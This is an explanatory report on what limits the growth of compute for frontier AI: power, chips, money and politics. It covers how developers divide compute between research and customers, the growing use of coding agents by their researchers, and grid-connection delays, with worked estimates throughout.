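# Compute bottlenecks and political constraints on frontier AI development, and whether AI can relieve them

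## What limits the growth of AI compute, and how a limit becomes a delay

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make them by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months. The work those chips can do is called compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to make the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Power grids, chip factories and company budgets rarely grow that fast, and voters and governments may block further construction. In late 2026, some researchers expected these limits to slow AI progress, while others thought that AI systems able to do AI research might loosen the limits first.

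### From money to a model

Expanding AI compute first requires money. Large technology companies fund chips and data centres through capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. Developers that own few data centres instead sign compute commitments, which are multi-year contracts for computing capacity that often oblige them to pay even for capacity they don't use.

The money buys chips, and the chips need a building with power. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, published the standard early estimate of these needs, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in August 2024. It puts the price of an Nvidia H100, then the most widely used AI chip, at about $30,000 and its power needs at 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking. At those figures, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion and need 170 megawatts. Newer chips can do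 more computation, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100 equivalents. Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, counts as 2.3.

In the data center, the developer does research and eventually produces a model. Analysts measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At their peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The run used 4 × 10²⁵ because chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other.

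Training compute is the compute used in the final run that produces a released model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, make synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and train models that the developer never releases. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, either for customers or for the developer's own researchers. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to make models: final runs, experiments and inference for its own research.

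New ideas contribute to AI progress by raising algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a training run needs only a third as much compute to produce an equally capable model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

### High prices and binding constraints

A binding constraint is the limit that currently sets the pace of growth, so loosening any other limit has no effect until this one is loosened. Electricity can hold up a whole project even though it is a modest share of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that if developers had to fund new gas plants for all their chips, this would add about 20% to their hardware costs in 2024, rising to 40% by 2030. A company about to spend $10 billion on chips would pay the extra. Delays are the bigger problem. In the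 United States, a transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits about five years on average for a grid connection, and a transformer can take up to two years to arrive.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, predicts that scarce capacity will raise the price of access to frontier models and push everyday users to smaller ones. A developer that can outbid the others can keep growing during such a shortage. High prices slow its growth only if its budget can't cover them, in which case money is the binding constraint.

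The table follows an imaginary developer, in thousands of H100 equivalents. Every number in it is invented.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it can pay for (4x a year) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Chips it can get (3x a year) | 150 | 450 | 1,350 | 4,050 | 12,150 |
| Chips it can power (2x a year) | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Chips it actually runs | 100 | 400 | 1,350 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

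Money limits the developer's growth first, then chips, then power. Power starts with the most spare capacity but grows slowest, so it eventually becomes the limit, and from then on the developer's compute only doubles each year, as its power supply does. Doubling its chip deliveries in year 3 would only give it idle chips. Real developers can grow somewhat faster because chips become more efficient. Epoch found that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.28-fold a year, which would turn twofold growth in power into roughly 2.6-fold growth in compute.

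### Turning a limit into time

Suppose compute grows g-fold a year, and a developer loses a share c of it once, after which growth resumes at the old rate. The developer is now where it would have been d years earlier, with g^d = 1/(1−c). Solving for d gives the delay:

d = ln(1/(1−c)) / ln(g)

If compute grows fourfold a year, losing half of it causes a delay of six months. Losing 10% causes a delay of about four weeks, and even losing 90% causes one of only twenty months. Delays are longer when growth is slower, so losing half at 2.5-fold growth means a delay of nine months. The effects of a cancelled data centre and an export ban can both be measured in months of delay, provided one can say what share of compute each removes.

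Unlike a one-time loss of compute, a cut in the growth rate causes a delay that keeps growing for as long as the slower growth lasts. If a developer's compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, after one year it has half the compute the old trend would have given, the same as a developer that lost half its compute at once. After three years, the developer with the one-time loss still has half, but the slower-growing one has an eighth (8 times its starting compute instead of 64). The slower-growing developer reaches 64 times its starting compute in year six, three years late.

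The formula gives the delay in compute, which may differ from the delay in capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it did so regardless of compute, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, and losing half the chips would cause a delay of a little over three months. But developers find better algorithms through experiments, which use compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. On that assumption, a developer that loses half of both its training compute and its experiment compute eventually falls six months behind in algorithms as well, so the delay in capability is again six months.

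### How fast compute was growing in late 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026.

By late 2026, the world's stock of AI chips was growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by early 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, Epoch AI reports. If these additions keep growing at the same rate, growth in the total stock will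 also settle at about 2.5-fold a year, so the recent slowing is about what one should expect unless sales pick up again.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold, each generation of runs must use a larger share of the world's chips or last longer. Neither can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If the largest run used 2% of the world's compute and runs kept outgrowing the supply at this rate, the largest run would need all of it within six years.

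### Epoch's accounting of 2024

In 2024, Sevilla's team asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exceeding OpenAI's GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. For each of four limits, they estimated the supply in 2030 and calculated the largest training run it would allow.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
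|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | time to process one batch of data after another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

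Sevilla and colleagues estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a longer run should together cut the power it needs by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or some 6 gigawatts. On these estimates, that is too much for a single campus but within reach of several linked ones. They concluded that the run was feasible, and that power would be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. They left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars for the cluster, and they considered politics mainly as a threat to the power supply.

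The study's predictions about chips have held up well. It named advanced packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks, and a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that these did limit production in 2025. The study assumed that the number of chips made would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year. Together these imply that the compute in new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually, and the observed growth of 2.5-fold is within that range. Large campuses have arrived earlier than the study projected. Epoch AI lists the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, which is already above the low end of the study's range for 2030. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

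The size of training runs is harder to check, because developers have published little about training compute since 2024. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would give about 8 × 10²⁶ by 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used around 5 × 10²⁶, though larger ones may well exist. The study also assumed that a company could put 80% of its chips into a single run, which looks too generous. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final runs in 2024. If a company put only a tenth of its chips into a single run, the study's central estimate for chips would drop from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 10²⁹ FLOP, below the target. By the delay formula, that drop amounts to eighteen months.

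The technical ceiling may be lower than the 2024 study estimated. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between chips begins to hamper scaling at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size of the run that the 2024 study called feasible, though it suggests that larger batches might avoid the problem. Epoch's 2025 follow-up still expected the trends to last until 2030. But *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation, along with chips and energy, among the most credible reasons that progress might fall below trend, and adds that automating AI research could instead speed it up.

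### Two rival arguments

The case for a slowdown runs like this:

1. AI progress needs growing compute, for experiments as well as for final runs.
2. Power, chips, money and politics will slow the growth of compute.
3. AI cannot supply more of these in time.
4. So AI progress will slow.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, quantifies the second premise by forecasting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Whitfill and colleagues model how a slowdown would affect AI's time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for the software tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts as reported in 2025, they project that systems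 that can do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

That result depends heavily on premise 1, which the model's builders openly say they assume. They also tested two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. This is good evidence that more compute helps when algorithms don't change, which nobody on the other side denies. The test cannot show whether algorithms could improve without more compute.

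The opposing argument attacks premises 1 and 3, and can afford to grant the second:

1. Automated researchers can raise algorithmic efficiency enough to make up for missing compute, or can expand the supply of compute.
2. Those gains do not run out as the easy improvements go.
3. They arrive before the limits have done much damage.
4. So AI progress need not slow.

If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, automated researchers would have to raise the growth of algorithmic efficiency from threefold to sixfold a year to keep effective compute on its old path. That is demanding, but less so than the scenarios that get most of the attention. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up through its own results, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A software intelligence explosion is the version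 in which both the stock of compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The second argument depends on neither, because its conclusion is only that progress keeps its pace.

The first route depends on whether research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists express how easily one input replaces another as an elasticity of substitution. The second route has already partly begun, because better models earn more revenue, which companies spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is at work inside AI companies. The loop helps while money is the binding constraint. Once the constraint is power or permission, extra revenue mostly raises the price of sites that already have both, and AI would have to shorten the wait for new sites.

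## How AI companies divide their compute between research and customers

A developer that can't get more chips has to divide the ones it has among four uses: final training runs, experiments, inference for its own researchers, and inference for customers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its IPO prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

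Companies can move chips between jobs within days. In August 2026, new security rules restricted OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed capacity.

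### Revenue now or a better model later

A developer that has already rented its chips pays the same whether it uses them for research or for paying customers, so moving compute from research to customers changes only its revenue. *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, reached 70% in October 2025. At that margin, a dollar of compute used for customers brings in about $3.33. The developer should use that dollar for research only if doing so will add more than $3.33 to later revenue, after a discount for the wait and for the chance that the research fails.

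A developer with total compute C chooses the amount R to put into research that maximises S(C − R) + V(R), where S is the revenue from serving customers now and V is the present value of the revenue that research will add later. At the best split, S′(C − R) = V′(R), so the last chip is worth the same in either use. The same rule applies within research, where the last chip should add as much to future models in an experiment as in a final training run.

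The $3.33 is an average, and the last chip used to serve customers may bring in less. A developer short of chips could turn away free users first, then the customers who pay least. But customers who leave may not come back, and many of Anthropic's largest clients have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Investors who want earnings sooner would also press the developer to use more chips for customers.

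### How little goes to final runs

The best-known estimate of how a developer spends its research compute is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from investor documents seen by journalists that September, which put the year's training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into a total of $5 billion of research compute, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

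Epoch AI estimated the share of research compute spending that went to final runs by pricing the runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to March 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $500 million for all the models. The finding that final runs took a tenth of research compute therefore depends heavily on one model. But even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of research compute spending.

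One company in one year might be an exception. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and had to publish their research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the cost of the models each company released, allowing a quarter's lag between paying for a model and releasing it. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

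cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that it achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections, costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
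|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share may not be meaningful, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%, though that figure is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its reported spending leaves out the hardware it owns. All three figures are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

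Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss because all three companies share it, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either MiniMax or Z.ai. Experiments are expensive because a developer often can't tell whether a new method will work in a large model without testing it at scale. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far more on experiments than on final runs, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, even though companies behind the frontier might be expected to skip many experiments by copying what already works.

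The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to final training runs may have shrunk further in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research compute spending was projected to rise that year from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

### Research against customers

The split between research and customers varies more, both between companies and from year to year.

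| | Research | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion (66%) | at most $2.4 billion (27%), plus free access |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) |

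OpenAI's figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 split from press reports. It counted $4.1 billion of reported training costs as research compute, and calculated the cost of serving customers from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI calls the result somewhat speculative, but its total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that The Korea Times found in the prospectus.

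Using the same filing, Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude accounted for up to another 7%.

The fall in the customers' share is puzzling. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A year later it earned $6.84, or about $5.50 after marketing and the fees it pays to partners. Under the rule above, an increase this large would be a reason to move chips to customers, and the company acknowledges that demand exceeds its available compute.

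One explanation is that research became more valuable too. Better models had just helped multiply Anthropic's revenue fourteenfold in a year, so its managers had good reason to expect a large payoff from the next model. Anthropic may also have found that it could serve many more customers with few extra chips, or it may have been slow to adjust. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply.

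### Researchers become heavy customers

Until recently, inference for a developer's own researchers was too small to matter. In July 2026 OpenAI stated that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, mostly running AI agents that write and test code, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. The figure is evidence of very fast growth from almost nothing, but the resulting share cannot be calculated from it.

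OpenAI's usage data show a similar rise. The median user in its research department generated 56 times as much text and code with Codex, its coding agent, in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

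In early October Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. The median has since grown slightly more slowly, rising 62% from September to October, but use at the 90th percentile more than doubled. New models may be part of the cause. Usage began rising quickly in late July, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that this was when OpenAI's staff gained access to Astra.

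These numbers give a rough lower bound on the agents' compute use. A tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day, and another four-tenths at least $2,400, so the average across all researchers was at least $3,260. For every thousand researchers, that comes to about $800 million over 250 working days. If the compute costs OpenAI 30% of the list price, as its 70% margin suggests, OpenAI spends about $245 million a year on it. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, each thousand researchers' agents use at least 1% of research compute. The true share could be several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $23,000 a day. But even a 1% share would exceed 30% after five more monthly doublings, so either the growth slows soon or agents start to displace experiments on a large scale.

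Some researchers seem willing to trade some of their compute for access to coding agents. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI didn't test the answers by taking compute away, but the result suggests that researchers value the agents much more than the compute needed to run them.

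The list price is also the better measure of what OpenAI gives up when customers are waiting, because running a researcher's agents then means turning away paying customers. At that price, the median researcher's agents cost around $600,000 a year in lost revenue.

### When demand doubles and the chips don't

A hypothetical developer has 100 chips, divided roughly as Anthropic's were in early 2026: 66 for research, 27 for paying customers and 7 for free users. Demand from paying customers suddenly doubles, and no new chips will arrive for six months.

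The developer may be able to do more with the chips it has. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reported that better low-level software had cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and that a separate improvement had made generating text more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips can serve about 44% more demand.

The table applies the delay formula to the share of research compute lost, assuming that computing capacity grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025.

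| Response | Chips left for research | Research compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise prices until demand fits the old capacity | 66 | none | none |
| Serve everyone, with OpenAI's efficiency gains | 58 | 13% | 5 weeks |
| End free access, serve all paying customers | 46 | 30% | 3 months |
| Serve everyone at the old prices | 39 | 41% | 4½ months |

These delays come on top of the six months that the developer loses by getting no new chips.

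The loss of research compute depends heavily on the starting split. A developer that used half its chips for customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, would need all its chips to serve twice the demand. Even with the efficiency gains, it would lose 39% of its research compute, which would delay it by more than four months. It would almost certainly raise prices or limit usage first.

Within research, most of the cut has to come from experiments. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, they use about 7 of the 66 chips, so cancelling them would free only a quarter of the 27 that the new demand requires. The developer would probably let a nearly finished run continue, so the next model could arrive on time and the cut would affect the one after it. Researchers' agents are technically the easiest to cut, because they already run on the kind of system that serves customers. But OpenAI's survey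 suggests its researchers would resist losing agents more than losing some of their experiments.

The delay in the table is also based on the assumption that the developer never returns the chips to research. If it returns them after six months, it will have lost, in the worst case, 41% of half a year's research, or about two and a half months' work at the old rate. If the late deliveries double its compute, it could make up that work in about five weeks, but only by putting off other research.

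If a real developer runs short of compute while other companies still have chips to rent, it can pay more to rent them and avoid cutting either research or service to customers for as long as it can afford to. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure costs, which Anthropic attributed mainly to this purchase.

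OpenAI's record in 2025 is the closest to a real test of the other choice. The share of its compute used for research fell from about 74% to about half, so research had roughly a third less compute than it would have had at the old share. By the formula, that delayed research by a little over three months. But its total compute quadrupled that year, so its research compute still grew about 2.7-fold.

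## Electricity and grid connection

When AI companies complain that they can't get enough electricity, they may mean any of four shortages, and each has its own remedy.

A region may have too few power plants to meet its peak demand. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, failed in 2025 to buy enough generating capacity to cover the demand it expected. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts a shortfall for summer 2028. Both are shortages at peak demand, and 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024.

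Elsewhere the plants exist, but the transmission lines can't carry their output to customers. The grid operator then has to run more expensive plants closer to them. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

A project can also get stuck in the connection queue, even where the power plants and lines could serve it. Once approved, it needs scarce equipment such as transformers and turbines. By 2025, the makers of large gas turbines had sold out several years of future production.

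Slow grid connections can cause a shortage of generating capacity, and they accounted for much of the apparent shortage at the US grid operator PJM. The cost of PJM's yearly capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025, while many gigawatts of renewable projects had been in its connection queue for five years or more. According to Works in Progress, the auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of those projects.

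### From a site to a running data centre

A developer chooses a site and asks for a connection. The grid operator simulates the flow of power at peak demand with the new data centre added, and estimates the cost of any upgrades the grid would need. If the developer accepts the estimate, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes a price for it. The developer then signs an agreement, and the utility starts building. New power plants go through much the same process in a separate queue.

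Grid operators handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing to file one, so developers file speculative requests or request connections for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that now won't happen. In October 2025, requests to connect data centres to ERCOT's grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, although demand from all its customers has never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts.

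The table shows typical waits. The construction times come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The figure for Northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the United States, comes from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Stage | Wait |
|---|---|
| Request to signed connection agreement | 34 months (US median, 2023) |
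| Request to working connection, power plants | 55 months (US median, 2023) |
| Connection for a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Start of construction to 1 gigawatt | 12 to 43 months |
| Delivery of chips to paid use, at the cloud company CoreWeave | 3 months in early 2025, weeks by late 2025 |

Developers can build while they wait, so these times overlap. But a company that can finish a data centre in two years and might wait five for a grid connection has a strong reason to get its power elsewhere.

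### The largest sites and total demand

Epoch AI ranks data centres by IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. The whole facility needs about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much because of cooling and losses. In September 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 946 megawatts of IT power. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns it and shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software. By 6 November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, came third with 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three could easily be wrong.

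Since mid-2024 the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The sites now under construction imply slower growth. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If that sets the next record, power at the largest site will have doubled about every 16 months. Chips' work per watt grows 1.28-fold a year, so single-site compute would then grow roughly 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.3-fold since 2024. A project that hasn't begun could still beat Fairwater. The Colossus 2 site went from the first land clearing to 946 megawatts in under 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

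Forecasts of data centres' total electricity demand differ widely. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* cites a study backed by the Department of Energy that projects US data centres' use rising from 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 325 and 580 in 2028, which would be 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity.

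Extending the recent trend gives much higher numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. If they drew 71% of that on average, they would use about 620 terawatt-hours a year, two-thirds of what the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide, AI or otherwise. The IEA's projection amounts to growth of 15% a year, while Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling annually. Unless AI's growth slows sharply before 2030, the IEA's figure is far too low.

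### How much training a gigawatt buys

A gigawatt runs roughly 0.9 million H100 equivalents. If they all work on one training run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, and achieve 40% of their peak rate, they perform:

0.9 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about six times the compute of Grok 4, still the largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate.

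The least certain number here is the first one. Epoch AI's own figures give a range of answers:

| | Power (gigawatts) | H100 equivalents (millions) | Millions per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1,700 watts each | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| New Carlisle, early 2026 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026, IT power | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
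| Colossus 2, June 2026, whole facility | 1.32 | 1.11 | 0.84 |

The age and make of the chips, and whether the power figure includes cooling, explain most of the spread. OpenAI and Colossus 2 mostly use Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. The figure of 0.9 million per gigawatt is about right for a whole facility filled with those chips, but a third too high for the world's stock of AI chips.

The number format matters even more, because chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers behind the usual H100 rating. In 8-bit, a gigawatt could power about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, unofficially estimates that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that developers now train in 8-bit. By that estimate too, a gigawatt would be enough for a training run six times as large.

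Developers could therefore already power much larger final runs than any they are known to have done. At the 16-bit rate, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160 megawatts for 100 days, a sixth of Colossus 2's power. Final runs are smaller than they could be because developers use most of their compute for other work. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If half of that went to research and a tenth of the research to final runs, as its recent record suggests, that year's final runs would use about 10²⁷ FLOP in total. More power would mainly let developers run more experiments and serve more customers.

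### Paying to skip the queue

The usual reply to fears of a power shortage is that AI companies can afford to solve it. In Epoch AI's model, a large American cloud company's typical gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, and electricity makes up about $590 million of that, or 7%. The model assumes that the site draws 71% of its capacity on average, needs 14% extra for cooling and losses, and therefore uses 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, at a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

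theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts, calls this 7% a trap, partly because the price of the chips dominates the total. That is a fair warning to a company that rents computing power and has to plan for its energy bill. For a developer in a hurry, the high price of chips is the very reason to pay more for electricity. If a finished gigawatt site stands idle for a month, its owner loses about $660 million in other costs. That is more than it would pay for a whole year of doubled electricity prices.

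Developers are clearly willing to pay for power, but whether money can buy it quickly depends on which shortage they face. The best evidence comes from xAI. Its first Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought 140 megawatts into operation in 122 days. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks it may have done to get approval faster.

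Others plan to follow. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, and Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses, at several gigawatts each, intend to build and run their own supply. But when the research firm SemiAnalysis surveyed on-site generation, it reported that every major AI cluster outside Elon Musk's companies still ran on grid power. On-site gas also works less well when many companies use it. They avoid the wait for a grid connection but have to wait for turbines, and each order delays later buyers. Gas generation also pollutes the air nearby, which gives local opponents a reason to fight it.

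Developers could instead draw less power during the few hours when the grid is at capacity. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, tested this approach using hourly records from 22 grid regions, which cover 95% of American peak demand. The study treated each region's highest past demand as its limit, added a constant new load, and calculated how often that load would have to be cut to keep total demand under the limit.

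| Share of yearly energy the new load gives up | New load that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. In practice the cuts would be partial, spread over about 85 hours a year, and would last under two hours on average. On Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt site would lose about $21 million worth of use a year, which is negligible compared with the cost of waiting for a connection. Batteries typically run down after a few hours, so they are a poor substitute for a power plant, but they could cover many of these cuts.

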